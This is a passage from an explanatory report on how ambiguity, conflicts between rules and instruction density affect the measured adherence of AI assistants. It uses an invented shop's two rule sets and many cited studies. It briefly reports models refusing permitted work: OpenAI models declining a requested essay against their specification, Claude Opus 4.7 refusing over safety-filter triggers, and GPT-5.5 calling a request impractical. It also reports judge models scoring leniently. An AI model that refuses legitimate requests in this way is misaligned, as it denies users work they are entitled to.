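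He and colleagues also built a second panel from a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which read each rule using 12 strategies adapted from the principles lawyers use to interpret statutes. Under the narrow strategy, the model keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words. Under the broad one, it considers what the rule is meant to achieve, and under another it treats any list in the rule as complete. This panel ranked the two rules in the opposite order. The equality rule was the most stable of all 56, with an entropy of at most 0.03 bits, and the torture rule was the third most ambiguous, at 0.30 bits.

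The measured ambiguity of a rule therefore depends on the panel used. A model may give the same answer under every strategy when asked whether the equality rule applies to recipes, even though other models give the opposite answer. Detecting that disagreement requires a panel of different models rather than a panel of strategies. The panel of different models matters more for a study of adherence because the assistant and the judge that scores it are often different models.

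Giving all five models the same strategy also reduced disagreement. For a rule against making assumptions about the user, the broad strategy lowered mean entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 bits. But for a rule about preferring human control, telling the models not to stretch the rule to cases it does not cover raised entropy slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 bits. Since the instructions to readers change the result, they should be identical for both rule sets.

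### Rewordings that people accept as equivalent

In a further experiment, He and colleagues had a small model rewrite the five rules on which the 12 strategies disagreed most. They either prompted the model with difficult cases or trained it by rewarding agreement between strategies and closeness to the original text. Seven people then judged whether each rewording had substantially changed the rule's meaning. The table gives the best rewording of each rule. The rules are abridged, and entropy is averaged over the 5,000 conversations.

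| Original: the response must... | Reworded: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
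| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most annotators saw no substantial change of meaning in any of these five, though the majority was narrow for the torture rule. It averaged 0.43 on a scale from −1 (changed) to 1 (preserved), so four or five of the seven annotators thought the meaning was preserved and one or two thought it was not.

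Two texts that most people call equivalent can therefore differ tenfold in ambiguity. If the shop's staff agreed that sets A and B "mean the same," the sets could still differ greatly in ambiguity, and that difference could affect adherence regardless of who wrote the rules.

An obvious objection is that the torture rule did change. A soup recipe satisfies a rule against promoting torture, but a strict reader could say it breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture. He et al. make much the same point, noting that one version requires explicit denunciation and the other only forbids approval, although they swap which version came first.

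The objection seems right for the first three rules in the table, which changed from a positive duty to a prohibition. If so, part of the fall in entropy comes from the new rules requiring less. Hardly any response in an ordinary conversation promotes torture, so readers can judge nearly all of them compliant without thinking about what "promote" means. In a conversation about a war novel, they might disagree about "condone" as much as they did about "oppose". But this makes it even riskier to rely on people's overall impression of equivalence, since most of the annotators accepted a rewording that changed the duty.

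Researchers can check whether rewording a rule changed what it requires by comparing the majority verdict on each case under the two wordings. If the majority stays the same and only the dissent disappears, the rewording has reduced ambiguity. If the majority often flips, the rewording has changed what the rule requires. The check should use cases where the rule clearly applies, because a large number of irrelevant cases would hide the difference.

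People still need to read the results. When He and colleagues relied on prompting alone, the model turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original "song or rhyme" that promotes good behaviour. People can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the annotators overwhelmingly rejected the rewording.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Well before anyone measured the entropy of rules, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic compared general and specific ones in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wrote four principles against each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power, and nine variations on a single general idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". A feedback model used one list or the other to choose between pairs of responses, and its choices were used to train a preference model,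 which scores responses. The cleanest comparison kept the questions and responses the same and changed only the principles.

The 175-billion-parameter preference model trained on general principles did nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles on some traits. It was much weaker at spotting responses in which an AI insists on having its own identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Smaller models gained little from the general principles. Crowdworkers judged an assistant trained with the general principles and helpfulness data to be almost as harmless as one trained on a longer constitution. Kundu and colleagues concluded that a general principle can replace some of a long list, but that detailed principles give finer control over particular harms.

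They also saw a problem with leaving the AI system to interpret what is good for humanity. The same feedback model did all the interpreting in their experiment, so the results cannot show whether another model would have chosen differently. The later work on entropy suggests that it might have. Several of the rules that He and colleagues tested closely resemble the general principles, and the five models disagreed in 86% of conversations about one of these rules, that a response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. However, the tasks differed, and it is easier to pick the less risky of two responses than to decide whether a single response "minimizes" risk.

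### Do detailed definitions make judgements more consistent?

Some of the best evidence that detail helps comes from studies that change only the text of the rules and keep the cases and readers the same. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) uses the rules of r/AskReddit, a large discussion forum whose moderators have refined its rules for more than a decade. The same model audited 37,286 moderation decisions three times, first with only the titles of the rules, then with short descriptions and examples, and finally with the full text, including exceptions and edge cases. With titles alone, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous, and the full text lowered this by 10.8 percentage points.

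*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* reports a larger effect. Six models labelled 1,200 WildChat conversations in each of three categories, once with a paragraph defining the category and once with a detailed document. When labelling whether a user intended harassment, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per thousand with the paragraph and 0.4 with the document, a 57-fold reduction. Other gains were much smaller. For hateful content, disagreements between the same two models fell only from 4.1 per thousand to 2.2, probably because a short definition of hate speech is already enough to settle most cases.

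As with the torture rule, some of this improvement may come from narrower definitions. The detailed documents exclude hostility directed at the AI and fiction that has no real target, so the models have fewer conversations to disagree about. Narrowing a definition is a legitimate way to make it clearer, but the paragraph and the document no longer cover the same behaviour.

The benefit of detail also depends on the reader. When three people and three leading models applied the same detailed definition of non-violent crime to another set of conversations, the people failed to reach a unanimous label in 301 cases per thousand and the models in 84. The smallest GPT-5.4 model often matched harmful keywords and overlooked the exclusions that followed them. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that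 the same edit can help one model and hurt another. When they added context and three examples to instructions for scoring the organisation of student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose from 0.497 to 0.544, while that of Llama 3.1 fell from 0.547 to 0.529. (These are Kendall correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.)

Agreement between models also depends on the subject of the rule. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) found that scoring guides built on expert knowledge increased agreement by 22% in education and 27% in academic work, but reduced it in subjective areas. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), models agree fairly well on things they can observe directly, such as whether a response is a refusal, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. Adding detail to a rule that asks the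 assistant to be "tactful" may therefore not increase agreement much.

Added detail may lead readers to agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the scoring-guide clauses that five judge models disagreed about most. For news summaries, this raised agreement between the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, while rewriting an equal number of other clauses had almost no effect. But the judges' scores came no closer to those of human experts, and on two other datasets the rewriting did not clearly improve agreement either between the judges or with the experts. The rewriting model had no information about which reading the experts intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

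Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that readers understand a rule as its writers intended. In an example from *PReMISE* (2026), a judge model told to look for answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window, although the policy allows 30 days for electronics. If every reader on a panel made that mistake, the entropy would be zero. The shop can guard against this by having the people who wrote each set judge a sample of cases, and checking how often the panel's majority matches their verdicts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests the match will be worse for subjective rules. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement between people when they rated the quality of a task, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective scales.

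### Ambiguity in the shop's two rule sets

In the invented example, five reader models judge a sample of conversations against the 22 obligations the sets share. The shop excludes the model that helped draft set A from the panel, since its own phrasing may be clearer to it than to other models. Mean entropy is 0.20 bits for set A and 0.25 bits for set B.

To estimate the effect on adherence, suppose every disagreement is a four-to-one split. Each split contributes 0.72 bits, so the readers disagree in 28% of cases for set A and 35% for set B. Suppose also that the assistant always does what most readers think the rule requires, and that the judge interprets the rules like one of the five readers picked at random. The judge then marks the assistant down in a fifth of the disputed cases, which lowers adherence by 5.5 points for set A and 6.9 for set B. Ambiguity would account for 1.4 points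 of the original five-point gap, even though the assistant behaved equally well under both sets. If every disagreement were a three-to-two split, ambiguity would account for 2.1 points.

The result changes greatly if readers split differently on the two sets. If set A's disagreements were all four to one and set B's all three to two, the same two averages would account for 4.8 points, nearly the whole gap. The shop should therefore report how often each kind of split occurs as well as the average.

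It also needs enough cases to be sure that the sets differ at all. With 100 independent cases per set and four-to-one splits, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 0.09 bits, larger than the 0.05-bit difference the shop found. Distinguishing that difference from zero would take around 350 cases per set, and more if many of them test the same rule.

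## Measuring conflict between rules in the same set

Two rules can be specific and unambiguous but impossible to follow together. In a *direct contradiction*, one rule requires what the other forbids, so they conflict whenever both apply. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, found one in the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A general section told the agent to "ALWAYS use" its to-do list tool, while the instructions for committing code told it never to use the tool. In a *situational conflict*, the assistant can usually follow both rules, but not in certain situations. Suppose the invented shop has the rules "Answer questions about delivery dates" and "Discuss an order only with the person who placed it". They conflict only when someone else, such as the recipient of a gift, asks when an order will arrive.

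In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) write each rule as a precondition P, which states when the rule applies, and a postcondition Q, which states what the response must do. They define two rules of equal authority as conflicting if P₁ and P₂ can both hold in some situation, no response to it satisfies both Q₁ and Q₂, and nothing else in the document, such as an exception or a worked example, resolves the conflict.

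### How conflict lowers adherence

When two rules conflict, the assistant fails the check on whichever rule it doesn't follow. If five checks apply to every conversation, a conversation with one conflict can score at most 80%. If one conversation in ten contains one such conflict, no assistant can score above 98% overall.

When two rules conflict, their order can decide which check fails. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models instructions that no reply could satisfy together. When two of these were in the system message, only 11% to 36% of the replies that followed either one followed the second. This complicates the shop's plan to compare its sets on the 22 obligations they share. If a shared obligation conflicts with one found only in set A, its score may depend on which comes first in the prompt. The assistant is also unlikely to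 report the conflict, since at most 2.92% of replies to two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged.

Some pairs of instructions are difficult but not impossible to follow together. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) call these soft conflicts, and give the example of writing at least 300 words without repeating any. They measured soft conflict by giving a model two instructions at a time and counting the responses that broke at least one. Higher conflict scores correlated with lower adherence (−0.79 for prompts with two instructions and −0.37 for prompts with ten). The stronger correlation for two instructions is unsurprising, because there the score and the outcome measure nearly the same thing. The score also rises if one instruction is hard by itself, so the shop would need to test each instruction alone before blaming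 the combination.

### Reading every pair

A set of n obligations has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The invented set A has 30 obligations and 435 pairs, and set B has 26 obligations and 325 pairs. At a minute per pair, one coder could read all 760 in about 13 hours. Reading every pair is not practical for a long document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, from which Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules, which give 81,810 pairs.

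Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and compared only those that shared a topic or met other simple criteria. This cut about 15,680 possible comparisons to between 100 and 200, and the analysis found four direct contradictions. But no second person labelled the prompt independently, so it is unclear how many conflicts the method missed.

Filtering by topic can miss conflicts because conflicting rules may look unrelated. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), two models each failed in five attempts to find a conflict between coding rules that shared no vocabulary. Running the code on a recorded input exposed the conflict immediately, because a calculation that had returned 29.75 now caused an error. The models also missed some conflicts that the researchers created by writing rules to oppose existing ones. One model identified nine of the eleven pairs, and the other identified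 five.

Models also report conflicts that do not exist. Xie and colleagues grouped the Model Spec's rules by topic and asked Claude Opus 5 to find inconsistencies within each group. It reported 221, and human reviewers upheld 3. The researchers then required the model to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and check whether the surrounding text resolved the conflict. This time it reported 13, and the reviewers upheld 5. In one of the five, a developer asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for automatic processing. One rule requires the assistant to give the translation without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

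Another of the five is doubtful. One rule says the assistant *may* be polite to avoid making a user's concerns about their appearance worse, and another forbids flattery. An assistant that never uses the permission breaks neither rule, so this pair cannot lower adherence. The shop's coders should count only conflicts between rules that require or forbid something.

Checking rules in pairs, even perfectly, misses conflicts that appear only among three or more rules. A reply can satisfy any two of "at least 100 words", "at most four sentences" and "at most 20 words per sentence", but not all three, because four such sentences contain at most 80 words. To estimate how many ordinary conflicts its coders miss, the shop can plant some in a practice document. *ConInstruct* (2025) tests language models this way, using 864 instructions that each contain one known conflict.

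### Scenarios that force a trade-off

Researchers can also look for conflicts by writing situations in which they expect principles to clash. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write user requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

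The final analysis covered more than 300,000 scenarios and twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers scored the models' responses on this scale. They calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger one to measure disagreement. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

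Zhang and colleagues then had three judge models check responses from the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. A response failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
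| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues report that violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent where models disagreed, counting only scenarios in which all five OpenAI models failed. The lower figure compares the last row with the first (5.1% against 1.1%, or 4.6 times). The higher figure comes from grouping scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed; the rate rose from 0.7% at low disagreement to 9.7% at high disagreement.

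They focused on these cases because widely differing responses should include at least one that complies, if compliance is possible. When all of them fail, the specification may be flawed. In one of their examples, a user asks for risky information that might serve legitimate research, so assuming good intentions conflicts with avoiding harm.

However, most of the increase seems to reflect harder scenarios. Among scenarios with any failure, the share in which all five models failed rose only from about 5% (1.1/23.9) to 6% (5.1/82.1). Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one model passed in about 90% of scenarios. If the judges were right, a passing response shows that the rules could be followed together and so did not conflict. But the judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.42.

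Scenarios also can't show how often conflicts arise in use, because their writers design them to be difficult. They may even create conflicts by limiting the answers a model can give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when asked which of two values matters more, and the models chose one of these answers in 48% to 100% of cases. The shop should therefore let its assistant answer freely, since the assistant may find a response that satisfies both rules.

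### Does disagreement show a defect in the text?

Disagreement among all twelve models is weak evidence about any one document, because four companies trained them in different ways. The OpenAI models provide better evidence, since OpenAI intends them all to follow the same specification. But they differ in size and training, and Xie and colleagues point out that outsiders do not know which version of the specification shaped each model. Zhang and colleagues also accept that they cannot attribute the disagreement to gaps in the specification alone.

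Agreement among models doesn't prove that the rules are sound either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, and the judges considered these refusals a violation of the specification's rules on presenting any point of view. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* warns that models can resolve a real conflict in the same way, particularly if they come from one family and share its biases.

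The shop can separate the two explanations better than Zhang and colleagues could, because its rules are in a prompt that it can edit. It can run the same models with both suspected rules, then with each rule alone. If the models agree with either rule alone but disagree with both present, the combination is probably responsible. If they disagree in every version, the cause is more likely an ambiguous rule or a difference between the models. Before the shop counts a conflict, someone still has to explain why no response could satisfy both rules.

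### Translating rules into logic

A logical solver is a program that checks whether a list of formal statements can all be true at once. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas of the form "if P, then Q", then checked them with a solver called Z3. When requirements are inconsistent, the solver identifies a group that cannot all be true. Because it checks the whole set together, it can catch the three-way conflict over length that is missed when rules are compared in pairs.

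The solver found the 64 requirements consistent, but this check can miss conflicts between conditional rules. For example, "if a gift recipient asks about delivery, answer" and "if a gift recipient asks about delivery, do not answer" are both true if no recipient ever asks, so the solver reports no inconsistency. To find the conflict, the shop has to add the assumption that a recipient has asked. In general, for each group of rules whose conditions can occur together, it should assume that those conditions hold and check whether the required actions are compatible.

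Amazon sells a service based on the same idea. It translates a source document into formal rules, according to AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*. AWS's troubleshooting guide, *address failed automated reasoning tests*, lists an "IMPOSSIBLE" result. This can mean either that the rules conflict or that the facts given to the checker contradict each other, so the user still has to find out which.

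Translating the rules into logic is the weakest step. *PolicyKG* (2026) extracted 443 rules from a university's policies and found that a fairly simple logic, with added terms for obligation and permission, could express all of them. But a translation that fits the logic may still get the rule's meaning wrong. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), five structural tests caught only 9.2% of the errors that researchers had planted in translations. Hall and Eiers found that 12 of their 64 requirements produced different formulas on repeated attempts, for example because it was unclear whether a temperature range included its endpoints.

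Xie and colleagues avoided formal logic because it tends to lose defaults, exceptions and the differences between "may", "should" and "must". Formal logic works better for objective criteria such as tax rules and baggage allowances, which *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) uses as examples. The shop could translate its refund deadlines and price thresholds into logic and leave rules about tone to human readers.

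### Number, share and frequency

In the invented example, coders find 2 conflicting pairs out of 435 in set A (0.46%) and 3 out of 325 in set B (0.92%). Set B looks worse by both count and share, and its share is twice as high.

The number of conflicts and the share of pairs that conflict can rank rule sets differently. A set of 40 obligations has 780 pairs, so 4 conflicts would be more than in set B but only 0.51% of pairs. The results from Elder and colleagues show the same effect. Their average conflict score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten, but each instruction then had nine partners instead of one. Divided by the number of partners, the score stayed between 0.22 and 0.24 at every size, so the typical pair was no harder to follow in a longer list.

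How often conflicts arise in use can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the two conflicts in set A concern common questions and arise in 6% of conversations, while the three in set B concern rare ones and arise in 1%. If each conversation has five checks and the assistant follows one rule and breaks the other in each conflict, conflicts lower adherence by 1.2 points for set A and 0.2 for set B. Without them, A would score 87.2% and B 81.2%, and the gap would widen from five points to six. Conflicts therefore reduce A's measured advantage by one point, even though A has fewer of them.

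How often conflicts arise is the most useful measure for explaining adherence, and it does not depend on how finely coders split the rules. The shop can estimate it by counting the conversations in a real sample that involve a known conflict. It should still report the number of conflicts between rules, because a rare one may matter a great deal if it concerns safety or a customer's private information.

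### Priority clauses

A priority clause states which rule takes precedence when two conflict. If the shop adds "Privacy rules take precedence over rules about answering questions", the assistant should not tell a gift recipient when the order will arrive. The assistant must still answer buyers' questions about delivery and protect their privacy, so the clause acts as an exception to the lower-ranked rule.

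OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each section one of five levels of authority, and higher levels take precedence. Of the 81,810 pairs of rules that Xie and colleagues could have compared, 27,589 (about a third) contain two rules at the same level. The ranking settles any conflict in the other pairs.

Coders should add a priority clause to the conditions of every obligation it can override. In the invented example, the delivery rule becomes "answer questions about delivery dates, unless a privacy rule forbids it". They should not count the clause as a separate obligation, because an assistant that ignores it also breaks the higher-ranked rule, and a separate check would record the same mistake twice. If only one set has the clause, coders should note that the matched obligations differ in their conditions.

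The coders also need to check that a priority clause settles the conflict. "Use good judgement when rules conflict", for example, does not settle which rule takes priority. A reasonable test is to show the conflict to each coder separately and count it as resolved only if they all choose the same rule. Reporting the number of conflicts with and without the priority clauses applied shows how many the clauses resolve.

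The judge that scores adherence also needs the exception clause. If it is given only "answer questions about delivery dates", it will mark the assistant down for correctly protecting the buyer's privacy. If it is also given the exception, it can return "not applicable" for the delivery rule, and the assistant can score 100%.

Even when a priority clause removes a conflict from the text, the assistant may misapply the clause. Laddha and colleagues labelled instructions with priority numbers and told models that the lower number wins. Even with only two levels, no model followed the order in as many as 95% of its usable replies. Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode on, followed the ranking in 98.5% of the replies that chose an instruction, but in only 87.1% of all usable replies, because some followed neither instruction. Long rankings of general values may work even less well. Mahajan and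 colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its system prompt, and its choices often matched the ranking less closely than before. Once the rule set has a clear priority clause, though, following the wrong rule is a failure of adherence, not a defect in the rule set.

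## Rule count, length and instruction density

Language models tend to follow each instruction less reliably when given many at once, and this can happen even when the instructions don't conflict. A longer rule set may therefore get lower adherence whoever wrote it. In the invented shop, set A is longer. Its length could hide part of a benefit from the model's participation, or create an apparent benefit if the extra words make the rules clearer.

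"Longer" can refer to four quantities, and each could affect adherence by a different route:

- *Number of rules*: with more rules in the list, the model has more to search through, and a given rule may stand further down.
- *Instruction density*, the number of obligations the model must satisfy at once: each one is a further demand on the same response.
- *Words per rule*: more words can settle what a rule means, or bury what it requires.
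- *Total length*: a longer text leaves some rules further from the point where the model writes its reply.

The invented sets differ more on some of these than on others.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 24 | 19 |
| Obligations in the text | 30 | 26 |
| Obligations that apply in a typical conversation | 5 | 5 |
| Words per rule | 25 | 24 |
| Total words | 600 | 450 |

Total length is the number of rules times the words per rule, so the shop cannot change one of the three without changing another. Density can vary separately. Set A has four more obligations, but about five apply in a typical conversation under either set, because a rule about gift cards, for example, doesn't apply to a reply about a broken lamp.

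### How the score creates a gap

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, use two scores that give very different pictures of the same responses. Let s_ij be 1 if response i follows instruction j and 0 if it does not, for m responses with n instructions each:

- Instruction-level accuracy = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ s_ij
- Prompt-level accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ s_ij

Instruction-level accuracy averages the scores for all instructions, which is what adherence means here. Prompt-level accuracy multiplies the scores for the instructions in a prompt, so a response gets credit only if it follows every one.

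Suppose the shop's assistant meets each obligation 98% of the time, independently of the others, and every obligation applies to every answer. It then meets all 26 obligations of set B in 0.98²⁶ = 59.1% of answers, and all 30 of set A in 0.98³⁰ = 54.5%. Set A looks 4.6 points worse, although the score per obligation is 98% for both. This difference comes entirely from the choice of score, and it is nearly as large as the five-point gap the shop wants to explain.

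The exponent should be the number of obligations that apply, not the number in the document. If five apply, the assistant meets them all in 90.4% of conversations under either set, and the artificial gap disappears. The all-or-nothing score also magnifies real differences. The shop's figures of 86% and 81% per check would become 47% and 35% for conversations with five checks, widening the gap from five points to twelve.

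These calculations assume that failures are independent. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) checked this on 15 models, using 36 types of constraint that a program can verify, such as an exact number of paragraphs. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was only 0.067. Correlations were higher mainly between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that refers to the sentence count.

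A shop's rules probably have more such links. An assistant that doesn't notice that an item arrived damaged will neither apologise nor offer a refund. If it meets each obligation in 98% of conversations and the failures always coincide, it meets both in 98%, compared with 96% if the failures were independent.

The formula is also unreliable for pooled averages. With eight constraints, the models in Vasileva's test met each one 40.7% of the time on average, which would give 0.407⁸, or less than 0.1%, for all eight, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most of the difference probably comes from averaging strong models with weak ones, since a few strong models produce nearly all of the perfect responses. For the same reason, raising the shop's overall adherence to the fifth power would not reliably give its share of perfect conversations.

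A judge model can distort the comparison in the other direction. Harada and colleagues scored the same benchmark with a program and with GPT-4o as the judge. With five instructions, 57.4% of responses followed all of them according to the program, and 81.5% according to the judge. With ten, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. The judge's error grew from 24 points to 44, which hid much of the decline. If the shop's judge is similarly lenient when more obligations apply, it will favour the denser set. Asking about one obligation at a time may help, but the shop should still compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones at low and high density.

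### Does each rule become harder to follow?

Adherence per obligation falls as rules are added, so the scoring method does not fully explain the decline. Harada and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, writing tasks with one to ten instructions. They kept the task the same as they added instructions, and combined only instructions that a single response could satisfy. Instruction-level accuracy declined, though much less than prompt-level accuracy.

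Vasileva found that with k constraints, the average pass rate per constraint was close to 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), so each added constraint lowered the rate by about 8% of its previous value. When fitted to the results for one to eight constraints, the formula predicted those for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The pool of constraints was no harder at high counts than at low ones, so the number of constraints itself seems to cause the decline.

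The strongest model, GPT-5.5, satisfied all its constraints less than half of the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six, and 12 of the 15 models reached it at three or fewer. But many of the constraints were word puzzles, such as avoiding a common letter throughout or writing a sentence that correctly reports its own word count, and the models met a single constraint only about 71% of the time. Reliability fell twice as fast for rules about structure and order as for rules about words. Models had the most trouble with constraints they had to track throughout a response, and little trouble including a required word. The shop's density figure would therefore be more informative if it separated obligations the assistant can meet in one sentence, such as apologising, from those that apply to the whole reply, such as keeping it short.

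Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested more rules, up to 160 for a short essay. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a paragraph count, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or prohibited particular words. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen 35B | Qwen 27B |
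|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 58.8 |
| 20 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 59.4 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| 40 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 80 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

With 120 rules or more, no model wrote a perfect essay.

Part of this collapse comes from counting only essays that follow every rule. If failures are independent, Claude Sonnet 5 would need to follow each rule about 99.4% of the time to produce 93.8% perfect essays with ten rules. At the same reliability, 40 rules would give 77% perfect essays. The actual 23.8% corresponds to about 96.5% adherence per rule, so a fall of only three points per rule, compounded over 40 rules, accounts for the difference between 77% and 24%.

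The real fall is probably a little larger than the average shows. The five permanent rules, which Eliav describes as the harder kind, make up half of the list at ten rules but only an eighth at 40. The average rule therefore became easier as the list grew, which partly offsets any drop in how often the model follows each rule.

Conflicts between instructions can also be mistaken for an effect of density. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew up to 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22, without removing incompatible ones. As the number of instructions rose from one to 20, the share that models followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. But 15 of the 231 possible pairs are logically impossible to follow together. Nine of these involve an instruction to answer in valid JSON, a data format that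 does not allow headings or bullet points. A random list of five instructions contains 0.6 impossible pairs on average, and a list of 20 contains 12.

These contradictions explain only part of the decline. A model could avoid all 15 impossible pairs by ignoring four instructions (JSON, the code block, all lower case and one of two word limits) and still follow at least 16 of 20, or 80%. GPT-5-mini fell to 20%, even though it had fewer significant conflicts between pairs than the other two models. For that model at least, the number of instructions seems to matter more than which ones they are.

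### From seven constraints to five thousand keywords

The IFScale benchmark isolates the effect of the number of instructions by using only one kind of instruction. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models from seven providers to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. With 500 words to include, the best model included 68% of them.

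Newer models far exceed that result. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Three of the original models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed much as before, but the newer ones were reaching 100% at 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

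Beyond their limits, the models often failed in ways that had little to do with forgetting. Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output allowance for reasoning and returned almost no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped to explain that the request was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many requests because chance combinations of words set off a safety filter. Arize removed the suspicious words and retried, so its results for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out some of these refusals.

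GPT-5.5 could include 5,000 keywords in a report, but when given seven of Vasileva's constraints, it satisfied them all less than half the time. The first result is scored per word and the second is all-or-nothing, but changing the scoring could not close a gap that large. The number of rules a model can follow therefore depends on what the rules ask for. Including a word is about the easiest request, because the word is in the prompt, one use satisfies the instruction, and nothing else in the report can undo it. Stronger models have since appeared and may well handle mixed constraints better too, but none of the studies described here tested them.

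### Instruction capacity and behavioural rules

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tries to measure, in standard units, how many rules a model can follow at once. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another, and must copy the text with the replacements made. The rules are equally simple and independent of each other, and a program can determine the correct word for every position. Across 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini could follow 37 to 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, this fell to 18 or 19.

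That drop is the clearest evidence that the number of rules differs from the demand they place on a response. The model had the same kind of list in both cases, and its capacity halved because the rules applied more often.

The capacity figure is less reliable. A follow-up paper, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), found capacities of 10 to 36 rules across seven models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, two Gemini Flash Lite models and three NVIDIA Nemotron models). It used a threshold of 50% correct, which should give a higher capacity than the earlier 95%. Yet GPT-4o mini's capacity was at most 36 rules, compared with 37 or 38 before. The results differ because the follow-up counts errors differently and allows the spread in difficulty between requests to change with the load.

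The follow-up separates three kinds of error that the earlier score mixed together or missed. The model may lose its place in the text, carry out a rule wrongly, or apply a rule to a word the rule does not cover, which Kutomanov calls a misfire. An independent analysis of the original data had found that misfires were widespread. In 66% of the answers where the model changed words it should have left alone, it also made every required replacement correctly and would have received a perfect score.

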